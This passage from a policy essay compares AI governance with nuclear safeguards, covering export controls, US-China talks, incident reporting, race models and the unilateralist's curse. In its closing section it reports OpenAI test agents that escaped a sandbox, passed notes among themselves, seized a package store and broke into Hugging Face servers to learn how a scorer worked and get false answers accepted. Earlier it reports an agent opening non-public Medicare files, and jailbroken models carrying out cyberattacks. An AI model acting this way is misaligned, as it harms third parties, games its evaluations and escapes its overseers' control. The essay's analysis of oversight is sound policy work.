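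American officials can check who bought a chip and sometimes where it ended up, but these checks don't show what anyone trains on it. A seller that breaks the rules faces fines, and its managers may go to prison. The government can also put foreign companies on a trade blacklist, though its departments do not always agree on which ones to list. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for leaving a company with ties to a suspected chip smuggler off the blacklist. It also reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule issued under Commerce's name.

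Export controls also have a long history in nuclear oversight, but countries that accepted nuclear safeguards could buy reactors and fuel in return. The United States has not offered China a similar deal, in which China could buy the best American chips if it accepted inspections. The chip controls may slow Chinese developers, but they don't let anyone see what laboratories in either country are doing.

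On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed a White House accord with the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. The accord is domestic, so it gives foreign governments no right to see what the auditors find. If the companies published the audits, other governments could compare them with the companies' own claims.

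### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and President Xi Jinping first agreed to government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. AI safety was therefore on the same agenda as tariffs and investment, in talks led by officials who work mainly on trade.

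During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), is only a few sentences long. The White House fact sheet has much the same content but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

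Neither government has published a definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that before the summit the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that standard, each government would have to decide what threatens its rival's security. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

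These details matter most when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, gets into another country's systems. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, wrote that if agents reached sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline call would help only if the caller could also offer evidence, such as logs from the developer, and the other side could check it.

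Some people on the Chinese side wanted to settle such details quickly. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September and that China and the United States planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary called for a shared classification of risks, a list of incidents to report, deadlines, and consequences for a side that failed to report. This is closer to a working notification system than anything the two governments have published, but it is a media proposal, not an official Chinese offer.

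On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also referred to the two countries' agreed channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He did not say that either side would test the other's models or have to delay a release.

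### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the more general Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times, as HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* reported. China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Bessent left open whether a commander could approve a whole operation or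 a person would have to confirm each strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. If approving the whole operation were enough, an army could comply while software chose every target.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations, but it is vaguer because a "major military action" may consist of thousands of smaller decisions, while a nuclear launch is a single identifiable one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

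The two governments also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for their wider relationship, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The article reported no major breakthrough. The next AI dialogue had been planned for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but by early December there was no public indication of whether it had taken place.

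| Item | What officials announced | What was publicly known to operate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Regular exchanges on risks and benefits | One session, in September |
| Incident channel | A line for alerting each other to serious incidents | No published definition, contact point or first use |
| Testing before release | An exchange of best practices, which Bessent expected | No published exchange |
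| Human control of military AI | An understanding between the presidents, according to Bessent | No published text or means of checking |

The two governments may have done more in private. Early contacts between rivals often stay confidential, and the Cold War hotline also started with a short agreement and a technical annex. But other countries cannot rely on arrangements they cannot see, and a Chinese or American officer could not use the channel in a crisis without knowing about it.

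### A missing duty: the Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI found out what its agent had done sometime in August, after 44 to 74 days, and the Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. A duty to report the intrusion as soon as it was discovered could therefore have shortened the 84-day delay by at most 40 days. Shortening the rest would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents better, or the portal's operators to notice the intrusion themselves.

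No international agreement required anyone to warn Australia, though one does require warnings about nuclear accidents. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

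The convention covers accidents at reactors, other fuel-cycle plants, waste sites and some other facilities and activities, whether a state or a private company runs them. A state must give notice if an accident there releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's radiological safety. It must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must do this "forthwith", but the convention sets no limit in hours. The first notice gives the nature, time and location of the accident, and the state must follow it with information that helps others limit the harm, such as the likely cause and the weather. Every party also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

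These duties have limits. The state with the accident judges for itself whether the release could matter abroad, and the convention sets no radiation level above which it must report. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. A government that reports late faces no fixed penalty. Its neighbours can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins the convention.

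An AI convention on the same model would have needed several additions to help Australia. The duty to notify would fall on the United States as OpenAI's home country, so it would first need a law requiring the company to report to the government. The convention would also need a suitable threshold for notification, which is harder to set for AI because radiation crossing a border can be measured, while an agent that opens files may leave only a line in a server log. A threshold of deaths or damage to infrastructure would exclude the Medicare case, but one that covered every unauthorised access by an AI agent might produce so many notices that governments overlooked the serious ones.

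Existing regional and state rules would not have required companies to notify the Australian government. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, and defines these incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. The US-Chinese channel covers only those two countries. Australia belongs to the network of AI institutes, but membership gives it no right to incident reports from companies.

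Without a duty to report incidents, the public record depends heavily on journalists. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite data from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor gathers its cases from news reports, so the rise partly reflects growing press interest in AI. It also misses incidents that companies keep to themselves, which would have included OpenAI's intrusion in Australia if nobody had disclosed it.

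### Why Washington and Beijing resist stronger limits

The Trump administration objects to international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States would not accept rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", although he added that it had "some bad elements" and needed watching, according to VOA. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

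Bessent makes a security argument for the same policy. The Straits Times reported him as saying that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a limit that slowed both countries equally would still hurt the United States, because the country would give up an advantage it expected to keep. The argument is weaker where American systems are themselves the danger, as in the Medicare case. Officials have not been entirely consistent. Mint cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations.

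The Chinese government says it favours international governance. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. It has since proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but it publicly resists control by the United States. On 1 December 2026, its commerce ministry said that the new American rules on chips and remote computing were an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* (2026). Because it sees export controls this way, it has reason to suspect that an inspection scheme would serve the same purpose.

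Beijing has said much less about whether it would admit foreign inspectors. Analysts at Chatham House argue that it could not accept verification that gave third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. They also argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. These are outside interpretations, though they fit what both governments have done. New START solved a similar problem by letting host countries cover their warheads during inspections. AI inspectors would need a way to check a model without being able to copy its weights, because anyone with a copy would have the whole product.

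OpenAI and Anthropic, which would both be subject to stronger limits, have supported some limits. On 23 September their heads, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. Eleven days earlier, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

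Both men have commercial interests at stake. Large companies can bear the costs of regulation more easily than small competitors, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. But promises by two companies do not bind their rivals, and a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. Both men therefore have a reason to take the problem to governments, even if they also stand to gain.

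The Security Council could in principle act without waiting for a treaty. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution could require states to make AI developers report serious incidents and to warn any country whose systems were affected, but the United States or China could veto it.

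## How could gaps in oversight let misuse through?

Weak oversight can let misuse through when someone finishes a harmful act before an inspector notices, works from a country that does not forbid it, or goes ahead alone after everyone else has decided against it. These problems need different remedies. More frequent inspections, for instance, would not stop a factory owner whose exports are legal in his country.

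### Late detection

In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA says that safeguards should deter states "through the risk of early detection", though it calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable". If inspectors arrive after the misuse is complete, other governments can no longer prevent it, and punishing a state is harder once it has a bomb.

A hypothetical example shows how much the frequency of inspections matters. Suppose a state needs three months to divert uranium and turn it into weapon parts, and each inspection in that time has an 80% chance of detecting the work. With monthly inspections, the state must get past three, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance of detection is about 99%. With inspections every six months, there is only a 50% chance that one falls within the three months, so the chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%.

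A government deciding whether to cheat would weigh these odds against what it stands to gain. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from finishing and *C* the loss if it is caught early. A government that cared only about the average result would cheat if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*. With monthly inspections, the gain would have to exceed about 124 times the loss. With six-monthly inspections, it would only have to exceed two-thirds of the loss. Real leaders don't calculate this precisely, but the comparison shows why rare inspections may fail to deter cheating even if each one is thorough.

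The 40% figure applies if the state starts at a random moment. A state that knows the schedule can start the day after an inspection and finish before the next, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. Two surprise visits a year, on random dates, would give a chance of detection of about 35% no matter when the state started.

The 99% figure also depends on each inspection having an independent chance of catching the state, but a trick that fools one inspector may fool the next. In the extreme case, where the trick either always works or always fails, monthly inspections would catch the state only 80% of the time.

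How long inspectors have to detect a diversion depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to make weapon parts from plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium, and only days or weeks from purer material. Its standard is that inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the time this conversion takes, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in the United States.

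These conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, including the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. A less prepared state would take longer, and so would one that removed the material in small amounts to avoid attention, which would give inspectors more chances to detect it. But detection is useful only if it leaves time to respond. The Board took 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after finding it non-compliant.

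With AI, there is often much less time to catch misuse. Someone who uses a model to break into a network may finish within hours, so only monitoring during use could stop it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not learn what its agent had done until at least six weeks later. By contrast, training a frontier model takes months in a large data centre, which would give inspectors time to visit, as they can at an enrichment plant. But inspectors who arrive after someone has stolen the finished model cannot recover every copy.

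### The weakest jurisdiction

An exporter who cannot get a licence in one country may be able to make or ship the same goods from another, so one country with lax controls can weaken those of many others. For this reason, Fitzpatrick (2007) argued in US congressional testimony, *Nuclear Black Markets*, that export controls should apply in every country that can supply nuclear technology or lies on a shipping route for it.

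One example is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). Khan used the blueprints and contacts to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and he later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. An Iraqi memo suggests that he also offered Iraq help in 1990, but Iraq apparently suspected a trap.

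Libya placed the Khan network's largest order, for 10,000 centrifuges, which would have required about a million parts. In a 2008 report, the IAEA listed 13 countries from which companies or individuals had supplied Libya through the network: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A Malaysian engineering company signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 components and later said it had thought they were for Dubai's oil and gas industry. According to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, the network shipped sensitive parts to places with weak export laws, using documents that falsely named the final user, then secretly sent them on. Fitzpatrick said the network broke no laws in some of the countries Khan used.

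Intelligence agencies exposed Khan's network. On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, Italy, where American and Italian officials had five containers of centrifuge parts removed. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the seizure and says that Western agencies already had informants inside the network. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. A month later another container of centrifuge parts from the same ship arrived in Libya.

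Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980, but inspectors had not uncovered its nuclear programme. Libya had left its secret imports and experiments out of its declarations. More frequent checks on its declared research reactor would have done little to uncover equipment that arrived from Dubai.

Weak laws are only part of the explanation. Germany, Japan and Switzerland had stricter controls than most countries, yet they also appear on the IAEA's list. Laufer writes that American intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan, so that they could keep watching him. The United States cut aid to Pakistan over its enrichment plant in 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, it needed Pakistan too much to impose meaningful sanctions. In both cases, governments knew about the danger and had legal powers to act, but put other goals first.

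Khan's customers did not necessarily get a bomb. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture nuclear weapon components. The advanced centrifuges it had ordered arrived without their rotating parts, and much of its equipment stayed largely in packing crates. Iran did far better and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. Fitzpatrick thought Khan's help had let Iran skip many steps, but RUSI notes that experts still dispute how much difference it made.

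Two months after Khan's confession, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires states to adopt laws that include export controls. Fitzpatrick called the follow-through "feeble". The resolution did not say which goods states had to control, and it gave no body the job of verifying that they did. A country could therefore pass a law, never enforce it, and remain a convenient place to ship from.

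### What carries over to AI?

The IAEA noticed that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. AI models can spread in the same way. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it without an account or any monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Once one country allows a release, people in every country can get it. Even an EU order to withdraw the model could not recover copies that people have already downloaded.

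In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. When testers used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so it is not neutral, but other researchers can repeat the test because the weights are public. The following month the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If so, restricting access to a closed model delays attackers only briefly. Publishing weights also helps defenders, who can study a model and run it on confidential data without sending that data to a foreign company.

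Liability law may not discourage a risky release either. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Victims of bad advice would have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would also be responsible. A developer that expects no claims from abroad has less reason to worry about misuse there. Tran's argument is a legal one, and it includes no evidence that liability has changed any developer's decision.

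Providers keep more control over a model when users access it remotely than when they download it. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but in November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. Because the model ran on a service Anthropic could monitor, the company could investigate, close the accounts and warn victims. It could have done none of this if the group had been running a downloaded model. Companies that rent out computing power know who is paying and how much the customer uses, but often not what the customer is training.

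Chip smuggling is the closest match to Khan's trade, because smugglers have to move physical goods past customs officers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which workers relabelled some of the chips with the name of a fake company.

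Malaysia and Singapore, which both appear on the IAEA's list of countries that supplied Libya, are now on a smuggling route for AI chips. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips. A weak jurisdiction can therefore tighten its rules without a treaty, at least under pressure from a major trading partner. Chip smuggling also does not necessarily lead to catastrophic misuse, since most buyers probably want to build ordinary commercial products.

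New rules tend to come after the trade has already shifted. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute similarly argues that, for chemical and biological weapons, slow diplomacy and country-by-country implementation are poorly suited to fast, decentralised innovation (Global Challenges Foundation, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, 2026).

### Many independent deciders

Even responsible people can cause harm if any one of them can act without the others' agreement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone and who each have to judge whether an act would do more good than harm. Suppose that it would in fact do harm. Most of them will see this, but the act goes ahead if even one gets it wrong. The more actors there are, the more likely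 this becomes. If each of *N* actors has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging the act worthwhile, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 20 actors and a 1% chance of error each, this comes to about 18%. With 100 actors, it is 63%.

In the paper, the error rate depends on how harmful the act is. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a normally distributed (bell-curve) random error. A 1% chance of a wrong decision means that the true value is about 2.3 standard deviations below zero, so only an unusually large error would make the act look good. If the true value is only one standard deviation below zero, each actor has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

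In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues use this example in their paper but leave open whether publishing was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

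Publishing an AI model's weights is a similar decision, because one developer can make it for everybody and nobody can undo it. The developer may mean well but underestimate what attackers will do with the model. The unilateralist's curse describes how well-meaning people might supply attackers, but it does not directly describe the attackers themselves, who need no error of judgment to cause harm.

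The 18% figure holds only if the actors make their errors independently, and AI developers may not. They read the same research, hire from one another and often run the same safety tests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a standard test has a 10% chance of missing a danger. If the test misses it, each of the 20 developers has a 10% chance of releasing the model, and if the test catches it, none of them will. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 9%. Shared information can also raise the risk, because a misleading test may increase every developer's error rate and a developer may release a model because a rival has just done so.

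Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors could share their evidence, hold a vote, or each demand a stronger case before acting alone. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally likely beforehand, each of two actors should go ahead only if their estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold is one standard deviation. They also suggest that the actors could defer to national law, but if the effects cross borders, the same problem arises between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the act is the most likely to allow it.

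The same mathematics also counts against forms of oversight in which any member of a group can block a decision, because one mistaken member is enough to stop a good decision. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members had an independent 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a useful measure, the measure would fail 41% of the time. A global body that required unanimous consent before anyone released an AI model could block many useful releases for the same reason.

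Another objection comes from history. *The Progressive*'s staff were not the only people who acted alone for the public good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. They concede that it is "not at all clear" that greater conformity would have made history better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending such people, emphasizes this concession. But most of the people it could cite were challenging authority or spreading ideas, and a society can recover from a bad idea more easily than from the release of a dangerous pathogen. The argument for restraint is strongest where the harm would be both very large and irreversible.

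### States and small groups

Governments designed nuclear oversight mainly to restrain other governments. Inspectors can visit a state's declared facilities, and sanctions can damage its economy. A state also needs large plants and many years to produce its own bomb material. Even with a state budget, a willing supplier and roughly two decades, Libya produced no enriched uranium. A small group would probably have to steal material that a state had already made. Guards and good accounting at the plant would matter more against such a group than the threat of sanctions. Fitzpatrick found little public evidence in 2007 that terrorists had tried to acquire nuclear weapons, though Al Qaeda had said it wanted them.

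AI narrows the gap in access between states and small groups. A criminal can subscribe to the same model that an intelligence agency uses, and a group that hides its identity has little to fear from sanctions. But states still have more money and skilled staff, and they can run open models on their own chips, where no company can monitor how the models are used. Monitoring by AI companies may therefore work better against small groups than against states, whereas nuclear safeguards work mainly on states.

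### How much does AI help attackers?

Researchers call the extra success that AI gives an attacker "uplift". To measure it, they have to compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. In a small trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the company's Claude Opus 4 model scored 63%. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. But the trial measured written plans, and many people who can write a plan could not carry it out.

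A larger trial tested practical work and found no clear benefit from AI. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do now.

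Evidence of real misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks, where an attacker needs no laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported an attack on about 30 organisations in which it estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the break-in attempts succeeded, and the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work. The attackers were also skilled enough to build the system that directed the model.

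Neither case had a comparison group, so nobody knows how much the attackers would have achieved without AI. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the malicious users it had caught were mostly using its models to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new abilities from them. Speed can still matter, since a gang that once attacked two companies a month might now attack ten. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks, but did not establish whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Most of the detailed cases come from companies monitoring their own services. Nobody keeps comparable records for downloaded models, so the public record probably understates how much attackers use those models.

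## How could gaps in oversight make accidents and war more likely?

Accidents and wars can happen without a malicious user. A developer that fears losing to a rival may skip safety work, and a government that cannot count its rival's missiles may build too many of its own. Warnings and lessons can also fail to reach the people who need them. Better oversight could help with all of these problems, but judging from models of technology races, some kinds of openness might make them worse.

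### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

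Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters is set by *µ*. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when *µ* is large, dropping precautions rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

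Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table below, Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams, and the highest possible safety level is 1. The last two columns use the formulas with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
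|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. If a team cut its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. This cancels the gain, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety.

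A team that knows only its own capability takes risks with safety if it is weak. At a capability of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, so if it wins against an even weaker rival, the chance of disaster is 75%.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.3 and its rival 1.0. To overtake, the rival must set its precautions more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader sets its precautions at 0.8, the rival can win by choosing just under 0.5, and at maximum enmity it prefers any chance of success to losing. The two undercut each other until the leader reaches 0.3, when the rival can't overtake even by taking no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. Two teams drawn at random are close enough for such undercutting three-quarters of the time.

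Learning a rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%, which counts against more openness. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The effect reverses when *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, where the risk is about 67% with public knowledge and 78% when teams know only their own capability. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, whatever the teams know. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 2, for example, the 42% falls to 23%.

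### When luck matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the probability that state 1 beats state 2 is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time when *m* = 1 and 99% of the time when *m* = 10.

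Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive (when *m* is high), because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning. In the high-enmity example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, since a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to take risks and a state that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still be likely to win.

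They also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. The risk goes up, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This case is closer to AI, where a company that never takes the lead can still cause an accident while testing a model.

The paper's historical cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. Nobody can measure *m* for a real race, so a government applying the theory to AI would have to guess whether openness would help.

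### Knowing a rival's capability and checking its precautions

In both models, states or teams may learn how capable their rivals are, but they cannot hold each other to a safety level. An inspector who could check precautions would change the race. With the same lead of 0.3 and enmity at 0.9, the leader's safety level without inspection is 0.33, so its expected payoff is 0.33 and the rival's is 0.03. If both kept to complete safety, the leader would still win, but both sides would be better off, with payoffs of 1 and 0.1.

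A promise alone would not be enough, because once the leader committed to complete safety, the rival could cut its own safety level to just under 0.7, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of 0.1. Each side therefore needs proof, before the race is over, that the other is keeping its promise.

Inspectors can sometimes check a limit without learning much else, as they did with covered warheads under New START. An AI inspector could confirm that a company's test network had no route to the internet without telling rivals how capable the model was. Other checks would reveal more, because testing whether a model can escape a network also measures its hacking ability.

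Governments could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This resembles the bargain in the NPT. The pact would reduce the leader's advantage in some areas but could make both sides safer in the area that worried them.

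### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble. In May, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. Around 26 May, a company team noticed this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the package store. They took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The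 next day, agents began getting out through a different flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

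OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine part of the incident. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents could already produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers.

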